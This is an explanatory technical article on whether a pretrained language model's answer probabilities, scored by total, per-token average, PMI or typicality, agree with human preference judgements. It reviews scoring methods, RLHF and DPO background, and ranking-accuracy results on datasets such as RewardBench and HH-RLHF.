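# Whether a pretrained language model's likelihoods can encode human preferences without fine-tuning

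## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain it by running a neural network over a very large corpus of web pages, books and code, and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next word better. The pretrained model can assign a probability to any answer to any question, and these probabilities can be used to rank answers. People also rank answers when they say which of two they prefer. The question is how closely the two rankings agree when nobody has trained the model on human judgements. Close agreement would give developers a measure of answer quality with very little extra work, whereas the standard methods need thousands of human comparisons and a further round of training.

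*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), prints two answers to the prompt "What is malaria?", which comes from a dataset of human judgements that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. One answer cites the US public-health agency CDC and explains that a parasite causes the disease and mosquitoes spread it. The other reads "I don't know what malaria is." The annotator chose the CDC answer. It is not obvious whether an untuned model would give that answer the higher probability. Explanations of malaria are far more common on the web than statements that the writer doesn't know what it is, but an explanation can be worded in thousands of ways, and each wording gets only a small share of the probability. The non-answer may be more probable than any one of them because it is short and mostly repeats the question.

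### From next-token prediction to the probability of an answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, as Calvin University's teaching notebook *Logits in Causal Language Models* shows in code.

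p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, since it cancels in the division.

An answer is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens already in place. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens:

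p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A later draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), illustrates the process with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word. After "all", it gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all your" has about 0.07.

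Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of "all the" is about −1.08 and that of "all your" is about −2.59. The difference of 1.51 means that "all the" is about 4.5 times as likely as "all your". Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so many researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens.

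### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which people preferred. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, then used every pair from each ranking. Other datasets take their pairs from user votes on forums such as Reddit. Some use no human judgments, so "human preference" describes them only loosely. For example, Jurafsky and Martin note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, ranked the answers in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset.

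People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any score can predict their choices. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. At that rate, even a perfect forecast of the majority view would match the choice of any one of these labellers in at most about 84% of cases on average.

To get from choices to scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a score r, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

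P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that A is chosen. Equal rewards give an even split, a gap of 1 in A's favor means that 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. A score for this purpose therefore only has to get the differences between answers to the same prompt right. It doesn't need a meaningful zero point or calibration from one prompt to the next.

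This is why log-probability differences are the natural candidate. A pretrained model supplies one for every pair of answers, and putting log p(y | x) in the place of r gives a simple result:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A | x) / (p(A | x) + p(B | x))

If the language model assigns A three times the probability of B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 75% of the time. But the Bradley–Terry model does not require r to be a log-probability. Using one is a hypothesis about how people's preferences relate to the probability of text.

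Under a weaker version of the hypothesis, the model's scores only need to put the answers in the right order. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines the corresponding measure as the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. This is ranking accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%. It is an easier test than the full formula because scores can order every pair correctly and still be badly wrong about how lopsided the human vote was.

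Real preferences also break the assumptions behind any single-number score. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert notes that they drift over time, depend on framing, and can be circular on complex matters. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits those preferences. Log-probabilities can't fit them either, because a log-probability is also a single number.

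### KL divergence, RLHF and DPO

Training on preferences moves a model's probabilities, and researchers need to measure how far. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of how much more log-probability the new model gives them than the old one did. With π for the new model and π_ref for the reference model, the starting point from which training departs:

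KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the new model gives any probability to an answer to which the old one gave zero probability. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training moves the split to 90–10, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.37 nats, and the divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51. This asymmetry is one reason Lambert warns in *Lecture 1* that the common phrase "KL distance" does not describe a true metric.

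The classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, has three stages. First, contractors wrote example answers and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked answers, and the researchers fitted a reward model, a separate network that outputs a score r for any prompt and answer. Finally, they trained the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for KL divergence from the first-stage model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

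Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a reference model as the baseline for both. Afterwards, the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's acts as an implicit reward. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this reward. It is easy to misread as a claim about pretrained models, but a pretrained model on its own has no reference model to be compared with.

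### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a pretrained model "already contains" human preferences may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The boldest claim, the raw-likelihood claim, is that p(A | x) tends to exceed p(B | x) when people prefer A, with no special prompt and no adjustment except perhaps for length. This is plausible partly because much of what people write is meant to be correct and useful, and garbled or irrelevant replies are rare in edited text. But pretraining rewards a model for matching how often things are written. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. Developers want a model to recognize the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers, as an accurate predictor of human text roughly would. Li adds that typical style, formatting and tokenization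 all affect likelihood without making an answer more useful.

The prompt can mislead in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early test in which a GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, because pages with one such request often contain a list of them. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was guessing how the text would continue on a random webpage.

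The conditional claim is more modest. Let G be the event that a person would approve of the answer. The claim is that p(A | x, G) exceeds p(B | x, G) when people prefer A, even if p(B | x) exceeds p(A | x). Web text contains many clues to approval, such as votes, thanks and the publisher's reputation, so a model could plausibly have learned how approved answers differ from the rest. Ouyang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that context matters this much. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-3's weights were the same in both cases. However, the experiment compared answers that the models generated, not the probabilities they assigned to given answers. Worked examples also convey format as well as quality, so including them in a prompt is not equivalent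 to conditioning on approval.

The latent-knowledge claim is that a model contains information about what people prefer, but the likelihoods of the answers do not reveal it, so a researcher has to ask the model directly. The researcher puts both answers into the prompt, asks which is better, and compares the probabilities of the replies "A" and "B". A model that gives a popular misconception a probability of one half as an answer may still give "false" a high probability when the prompt asks whether the misconception is true. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) leans towards a view of this kind. It describes RLHF as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the ground that RLHF used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This argument is based on the size of the training run and concerns abilities in general, so it does not measure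 what GPT-3 had learned about preferences.

Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to "I don't know what malaria is" than to the CDC answer, but the order reverses when the prompt describes the writer as a doctor whom patients praise. Suppose the model also replies "A" with near certainty when asked which answer is more helpful, with the CDC answer labelled A. For this pair, the raw-likelihood claim fails and the other two hold. Poor ranking accuracy from raw log-probabilities therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks information about human preferences, and a model's skill as a judge doesn't show that its likelihoods rank answers well.

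### Why "frozen" does not mean "pretrained only"

Jurafsky and Martin use "base model" for a model that has been pretrained but has had neither instruction tuning nor preference training. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on instructions and, in most cases, on human preferences as well. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

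A model is "frozen" if nobody changes its weights while using it, so both base models and instruction-tuned models can be frozen. Many published results on preference "without fine-tuning" come from frozen instruction-tuned models, whose developers had already trained them on preference data. If such a model's likelihoods agree with human choices, the agreement may result from that earlier training.

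The effect of instruction tuning varies in size. Li scored 5,120 preference pairs by per-token log-probability with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The base model ranked 72.6% of the pairs correctly, and the tuned model 77.1%. In this comparison, most of the agreement above chance was present before instruction tuning, which testing only the tuned version could not have shown.

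A model labelled "Base" in the literature may already have been fine-tuned. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tabulates how often a model gives harmful answers a higher per-token log-probability than harmless ones. The figures under "Base" range from 13% for financial questions to 47% for questions about relationships. The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and "Base" appears to mean that model before the experimenters' own fine-tuning. A reader who took "Base" to mean a model that had only been pretrained would credit pretraining with a preference for harmless answers that may have come from Meta's later training.

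Even true base models are an imperfect test. Lambert observes that they are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected material that can include questions with model answers. Some of what looks like preference learned from ordinary text may come from this material, and developers seldom publish enough about their data to determine whether it does.

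## Scoring answers by their raw probability

To score an answer, a researcher joins the prompt and the answer into one text, runs the model over it once, and reads off the log-probability of each token. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens only. Including the prompt's tokens would change the totals of two competing answers by the same amount, leaving their order the same, but it would distort any per-token average.

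The sum should include the log-probability of the special token that language models use to mark the end of a text. Without it, the score of "I don't know" is the probability that an answer begins with those words, including answers that go on to say something useful. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to one only if the model has such a token.

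The wording of the prompt also matters. Li gave base and instruction-tuned models the same plain prompt so that the prompt's format could not explain a difference in scores. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) used the largest GPT-3 model to classify the sentiment of short texts by comparing the probabilities of the possible labels. Across 15 wordings of the prompt, accuracy averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points, so a poor result from a single prompt is weak evidence about the model.

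### Total or average

Suppose answer A has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and answer B has six tokens with probability 0.6 each.

| | Tokens | Probability | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 0.100 | −2.30 | −0.77 |
| Answer B | 6 | 0.047 | −3.07 | −0.51 |

A has the higher total, but B has the higher average. The Bradley–Terry formula would predict that 68% of people choose A if applied to the totals, and that 56% choose B if applied to the averages.

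The average avoids the total's penalty on long answers, but it can reward padding. If A's writer added three stock words, each with a probability of 0.9 under the model, A's total would fall to −2.62, but its average would rise to −0.44, above B's.

The total gives the probability that the model will write a given answer. Sampling one token at a time from this model produces A 10% of the time and B 4.7% of the time. The averages do not correspond to any such procedure. Exponentiating them gives 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B, which already add up to more than one, and the sum over all possible answers grows without limit as longer answers are allowed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, object on these grounds that rankings by length-normalised likelihood may mean little in practice, since nobody knows how to sample from the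 length-normalised distribution. This objection is serious for predicting or controlling what a model generates, but it has less force for ranking existing answers, because a ranking score does not have to be a probability.

The choice between the total and the average can decide the result of an experiment. Chen and colleagues note that the preferred answer in a pair is usually the longer one, which puts it at a disadvantage on the total. The four preference-tuned models they tested on one dataset ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly by the total and 53–54% by the average. They sensibly report both figures throughout.

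Averaging often helps, but the reason is less clear. Holtzman and colleagues offer two explanations. The softmax may leave too much probability on irrelevant tokens at every step, so that each extra token lowers an answer's score however good the answer is. Alternatively, the number of tokens may roughly measure how rare a phrase is in general, because tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common. Dividing by the number of tokens may then partly correct for rarity.

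### Frequent text and paraphrases

Likelihood depends on how often things are written, whether or not it is adjusted for length. Holtzman and colleagues observe that it reflects what people tend to write on websites that are easy to crawl, and that people leave much unwritten because it is obvious. They also report that models often assign high probability to generic wrong answers such as "I don't know."

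A good answer to the malaria question also has to share its probability with many paraphrases, a problem called surface form competition. "Surface Form Competition: Why the Highest Probability Answer Isn't Always Right" illustrates it with a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice, but a language model spreads its probability over every string that could follow, and much of it goes to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" may therefore get less probability than "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

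Their correction is domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral text from the same kind of task, such as "? the answer is:".

PMI score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | neutral text)

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.001 after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001. "Puddle" scores twice as high on raw probability. But "puddle" is only twice as likely after the question as after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" is a hundred times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" scores higher after the correction.

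Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 16 multiple-choice test sets without fine-tuning any model. With the largest GPT-3, PMI was best or joint best on 62.5% of the sets, the average on 18.75% and the total on 12.5%. The percentages of correct answers on five of the sets show how much the best rule depends on the task:

| Test set | Total | Average | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
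| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI's most instructive failure is on HellaSwag, where the wrong options are on topic but oddly written. An option's quality therefore matters more than its fit with the passage, and PMI subtracts the information about quality. People judging a chatbot's answers care about both relevance and good writing, so the correction could improve a preference score or make it worse.

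The claim that competition between paraphrases explains the gains is also less certain than the paper suggests. To remove the competition, the paper reversed the COPA questions, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of two possible contexts. It concludes that competition is the main reason raw probability does poorly. But scoring by raw probability did better on the reversed questions for only four of the eight models. It did the same for one and slightly worse for three, including the largest.

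*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that paraphrases cannot change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For instance, if the only two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the remaining 0.2 is less than the gap of 0.4. This condition holds for some short multiple-choice answers but not for paragraph-length ones, because any two paragraphs together have a tiny share of the total probability.

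### The likelihood trap

Good answers lose probability to their paraphrases, but that doesn't explain why the most probable text of all is often not good. Meister and colleagues cite machine translation experiments in which the most probable output was usually the empty string.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human quality ratings vary across the whole range of probabilities. They gave GPT-2 the openings of texts and selected 100 continuations with widely varying log-probabilities, which 146 crowdworkers rated on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers call the likelihood trap.

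Their examples include continuations from both ends of the ranking. One opening is about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A reasonable continuation about the team's players has a log-probability of −74, while another that soon starts to copy the opening word for word scores −14. Copied text is easy to predict, so ranking by probability puts the copy first. Ranking by average log-probability per token would give the same order, because all the continuations in the rating tasks were 30 tokens long.

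Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of much model output to the training objective. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving real text a low probability, but only lightly for giving bad text too high a probability. Good text therefore tends to receive a high probability, but bad text can too.

The trap matters most to someone searching for the most probable answer. Fewer than 0.5% of the continuations GPT-2 produced by ordinary random sampling scored above −58, although nearly half did for some openings. The trap will probably affect comparisons of two human-written answers less often, mainly when one answer is repetitive or copies the question. The location of the peak is approximate. When several raters judged the same texts in a follow-up, their agreement was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

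In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers paired continuations with equal log-probability, one drawn from GPT-2's unaltered probabilities and the other by a method that favours likely tokens at each step. At one common setting of this method, raters clearly preferred its continuations. Texts with the same total log-probability can therefore differ systematically in quality. This is more troubling for ranking than the first experiment, because no cut-off or curve applied to the total could detect the difference.

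### Typical text

Information theory offers one explanation for why the most probable text is so unlike what people write. Meister and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails, so the chance of getting one of them is about 8%, while the chance of getting 100 heads is almost zero.

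The sequences that do turn up are called typical. Their log-probability is close to the average for the process, which is the negative of its entropy. A text made by choosing the most likely word at every step resembles the run of heads, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same argument to explain why programs that choose words this way produce flat, looping output.

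Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) hypothesised in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that text seems human when the information it carries, −log p(y | x), is close to the model's entropy for that prompt. They estimated the entropy by sampling 100 texts per prompt and averaging their information. Five annotators rated each of more than 3,000 stories and summaries. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received higher average ratings than texts outside it, and the worst-rated stories tended to be too probable. The pattern also appeared when the researchers divided each text's information by its length. The models were GPT-2 and BART, fine-tuned on stories and news summaries but not on preferences.

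This suggests a different score, in which an answer loses points for any distance from the entropy:

typicality score = −| −log p(y | x) − H(x) |

Here H(x) is the estimated entropy for the prompt x. The score would rank both a garbled answer and a mechanical repetition below ordinary prose. However, the experiment compared groups of texts, so it does not show how often the score would choose the better of two answers. Typicality is also far from enough to make text good. Random samples from a model cluster around its entropy by definition, yet Zhang and colleagues found that unaltered random sampling produced the worst text of any method they tried.

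### Where likelihood has matched human ratings

However, other research has used likelihood to measure quality, with some success. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, scored summaries and translations with BART, a model pretrained to reconstruct corrupted text. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) describes the score as the average log-probability per token. The model scores a summary given the article, or a machine translation given a human one. Yuan and colleagues also tried ignoring common words and giving rare words more weight, but equal weights worked at least as well.

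Spearman correlation measures how closely the scores rank summaries in the same order as human ratings. It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On news summaries from seven systems, BART without further tuning reached 0.60–0.68, although those systems were easy to tell apart by quality. On SummEval, a larger set of rated summaries, it reached 0.25–0.32. If scores and ratings jointly follow a normal distribution, the scores order about 73% of pairs the same way as the ratings at a correlation of 0.65, and about 60% at 0.30.

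The translation results are easier to interpret because the researchers used Kendall's tau, which converts directly into the share of pairs ranked in the right order. Untuned BART averaged 0.281 over seven languages, or 64% of pairs. BLEU, an older measure based on matching word sequences, ranked 60% correctly. COMET, which its developers had trained on human judgements, ranked 67% correctly, only three points more than BART. But BART had a human translation to compare each candidate with, and someone who wants to rank a chatbot's answers seldom has a reference answer.

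Correlations varied most for factual accuracy. The Pearson correlation between BART's scores and human ratings of accuracy was 0.66 on one set of summaries and 0.009 on another, which came from XSUM, a dataset of news articles. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.) On the XSUM summaries, likelihood was essentially useless for judging whether a summary was true.

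*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 19 models, several of them base models, and added an instruction to the prompt, such as a request for a fluent and grammatical summary. With no instruction, scores from the six-billion-parameter GPT-J had correlations of 0.32 to 0.43 with human ratings of summaries, and the instruction raised these by at most 0.04. For translation, the average correlation with fluency ratings was lower, at 0.10 with no instruction and 0.16 with an instruction and worked examples.

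The dialogue experiments used only instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, and the version tuned on human feedback did worse than an earlier one of the same size. Its correlation with human ratings of whole conversations, averaged over the qualities rated, was 0.14, against 0.54 for the earlier version. BART-based scores failed on dialogue altogether. Dialogue is harder to score than summarization because a conversation can go well in many ways, while a summary has to match an article already in the prompt, which leaves relatively few good options. Preference data usually resembles dialogue in this respect.

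Likelihood does well when the comparison is designed to cancel its biases. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, in *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, had models score the same sentence, such as "Aalok and Ben are friends", after "Aalok likes Ben" and after "Aalok hates Ben". Because the scored words are identical, their length, frequency and possible paraphrases cannot affect the choice. Two base models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, agreed with people on 79% and 82% of the comparisons, and their chat versions did barely better. When the researchers asked the models in words instead, most results were close to 50%. This is good evidence that base models' probabilities reflect human-like judgements of what makes sense. However, a preference pair has one prompt and two different answers, so the biases do not cancel.

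### Tests on newer models

Later tests have mostly compared probability with correctness or with the verdicts of other models, with mixed results. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen2-7B to compute the perplexity of text from four generators. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so probable text has low perplexity. For three generators, lower perplexity was associated with higher fluency as judged by a language model (correlations of −0.77 to −0.88). These correlations compare averages over many texts, which usually agree better than scores for single texts. For the fourth generator, LLaDA, the correlation was +0.21, meaning that higher perplexity was weakly associated with higher fluency. LLaDA's fluency instead correlated with the variety of its word pairs (0.93), which suggests that repetitive text had low perplexity, as in the likelihood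 trap.

An average can also hide the part of an answer that matters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites work in which models had low perplexity on long documents but often failed to retrieve facts from the middle of them. Similarly, if one wrong number lowers the total log-probability of a 100-token answer by 3 nats, the average falls by only 0.03 nats per token, and slightly more predictable wording elsewhere would offset that.

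*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) recommends using probability to discard bad answers, but not to choose the best one. The paper classified answers as correct if their log-probability exceeded a threshold. Very improbable answers were usually wrong, but accuracy fell once the threshold rose above −1.0. This drop is limited evidence against choosing the most probable answer, since a strict enough threshold will reject many correct answers even if the most probable ones are the best.

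The broadest of these tests, *When are likely answers right?* (2026), measured the correlation between log-probability and correctness for base and post-trained models on several datasets. Both the strength and the direction of the correlation depended on the dataset. It was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, for both base and post-trained models. In general, the more questions a model answered correctly, the better its probabilities tracked correctness. Post-trained models mostly had positive correlations, but some base models had negative ones, which means that their more probable answers were more often wrong. A researcher using a base model on a new kind of question therefore needs some labelled examples to learn whether a higher probability indicates a right or a wrong answer.

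## Testing the score against human choices

A first test of likelihood as a preference score needs only a few hundred pairs of answers between which people have already chosen. The researcher computes the ranking accuracy and the mean difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which measures how strongly the model's scores favour the preferred ones. These calculations are easy, but choosing suitable pairs and ruling out other explanations for the result is harder.

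### Fixing the test in advance

Li treats ranking accuracy as a property of a model, a scoring rule and a distribution of pairs together, so an accuracy figure means little unless all three are stated. The prompt format should be stated too. Researchers should settle these choices before looking at any results, because trying the total, average and PMI scores on the same pairs and reporting the best one will overstate how well likelihood works. It is safer to pick the rule on one half of the pairs and report its accuracy on the other half.

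The test pairs should resemble the ones the score will rank. If the score will be used to choose between drafts from a medical chatbot, the test needs medical questions, pairs of drafts from that chatbot, and judges whose opinion matters. Pairing good answers with absurd ones would produce a high accuracy that might not hold for the chatbot's drafts.

Li counts a tie between two scores as an error, while Chen and colleagues count it as a success. This difference hardly matters, because at most 1% of pairs were tied in the runs for which Li gives tie rates. Ties between human judges matter more. AlpacaFarm, one of the datasets Chen and colleagues used, has several human ratings for each pair. When they included pairs on which the raters were evenly split, and gave credit for those pairs only if the model's probabilities were almost equal, the base model Gemma 7B's accuracy by the average fell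 from 53.6% to 40.6%.

### How many pairs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average when each observation lies between 0 and 1. Li applies it to ranking accuracy, where each pair counts as 1 if the model ranks it correctly and 0 if not. For the error to stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have K pairs, where

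K ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 738 pairs. Allowing an error of 10 points lowers the requirement to 185 pairs, and allowing only 2 points raises it to 4,612.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. The usual normal approximation requires about 385 pairs for a margin of error of 5 points. The bootstrap is another option. It repeatedly draws samples from the existing pairs, with replacement and at the original sample size, and records how much the accuracy varies. With 5,120 pairs, Li's bootstrap intervals extended about 1.2 to 1.3 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.9 points from Hoeffding's inequality.

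Both methods assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs taken from a single ranking are not. Nine ranked answers to one prompt yield 36 pairs, and a model that misjudges one answer will probably get several of those pairs wrong. In that case, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts. Li also warns that the inequality covers only sampling error. It does not account for wrong labels, unrepresentative pairs or test material that the model saw in training.

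The mean difference needs more care because a few extreme pairs can dominate it. Chen and colleagues show one such pair from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which a user thanks the assistant for advice about VPN services. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on how to compare the services, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." A version of the Pythia 2.8B model assigned the rejected reply a total log-probability 458 nats higher than the preferred one. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, this pair alone would lower the mean difference by almost half a nat.

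A single token can have a similar effect within an answer. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) reports that a few very improbable tokens often dominated the raw total, and it limits how much any one token can contribute. Capping each difference at a fixed size does the same for whole pairs. The number of pairs needed for a given absolute error rises with the square of the range of possible differences, so halving the range cuts the number to a quarter. The median difference is also worth reporting, since a few extreme pairs barely affect it.

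### Qwen2.5 on RewardBench

Li's comparison of the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B was part of a larger test of four sizes of the model. The 5,120 pairs came from *RewardBench* (2024), a collection built for testing reward models. All scores were per-token averages, computed with a plain prompt.

| Parameters | Base: ranking accuracy | Tuned: ranking accuracy | Base: mean difference (nats per token) | Tuned: mean difference (nats per token) |
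|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% | 0.20 | 0.35 |

All four base models did clearly better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. The largest base model was 11 points more accurate than the smallest, a difference more than twice the largest gain from instruction tuning. For the two smaller sizes, the intervals of the base and tuned versions overlap, so the benefit of tuning is uncertain. Bootstrapping the difference between the two versions would be a more sensitive test, because both scored the same pairs.

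The mean differences are small. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an unscaled difference of 0.20 nats per token would predict that 55% of people choose the preferred answer. Getting probabilities as well as rankings therefore requires multiplying the differences by a constant fitted on labelled pairs.

Li repeated the measurement with Qwen's chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The accuracy of the tuned 3-billion-parameter model rose from 72.3% to 77.2%, while its base version fell from 69.3% to 68.9%. Changing only the prompt format thus increased the apparent benefit of tuning at this size from 3 points to 8. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point in accuracy, but its mean difference nearly doubled, to 0.69.

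Accuracy also varied widely by type of pair. It was high for computer code and lower for safety, refusals and pairs designed to be misleading. The overall figures therefore depend on how many pairs of each type the collection contains.

The 72.6% figure does not show human-level agreement, even though the labellers employed by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another equally often. Those labellers were choosing between answers to the same prompt that could be close in quality, whereas many RewardBench pairs contain one answer with a checkable error.

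### Base models on human votes

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on 1,000 randomly sampled examples from each of six datasets. They aimed to explain what preference training does, but they also tested seven base models. Each cell below gives two accuracies in percent, the first using the per-token average and the second using the total.

| Dataset | Chance | GPT-2 | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
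|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 50 | 49.9 / 46.0 | 51.0 / 46.4 | 52.1 / 46.3 | 52.9 / 45.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | 50 | 50.2 / 40.2 | 50.2 / 40.2 | 53.0 / 42.1 | 53.2 / 40.6 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 50 | 40.6 / 23.9 | 43.9 / 23.5 | 44.9 / 23.8 | 44.3 / 23.9 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (training) | 50 | 56.9 / 35.2 | 57.6 / 35.6 | 58.1 / 35.1 | 57.7 / 35.3 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 50 | 81.5 / 65.9 | 90.3 / 69.5 | 93.6 / 77.9 | 93.5 / 77.4 |
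| Stack Exchange | varies | 29.5 / 21.0 | 31.9 / 21.7 | 33.0 / 22.6 | 31.8 / 22.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.2 | 2.1 / 1.4 | 2.4 / 1.4 | 2.7 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 1.7 |

The other base models were OLMo 7B, Gemma 7B and a smaller Pythia, and their results were mostly similar.

In the last two rows, a model got credit only if it put all the answers to a prompt in the right order. The four answers in an UltraFeedback example can be ordered in 24 ways, so random guessing succeeds about 4.2% of the time. For Stack Exchange, a site where users vote on answers to questions, chance is 50% with two answers and 17% with three. The low percentages in these rows don't mean that likelihood was wrong about most pairs, but the UltraFeedback results are still below chance. Any ties in GPT-4's scores would have made an exact match harder.

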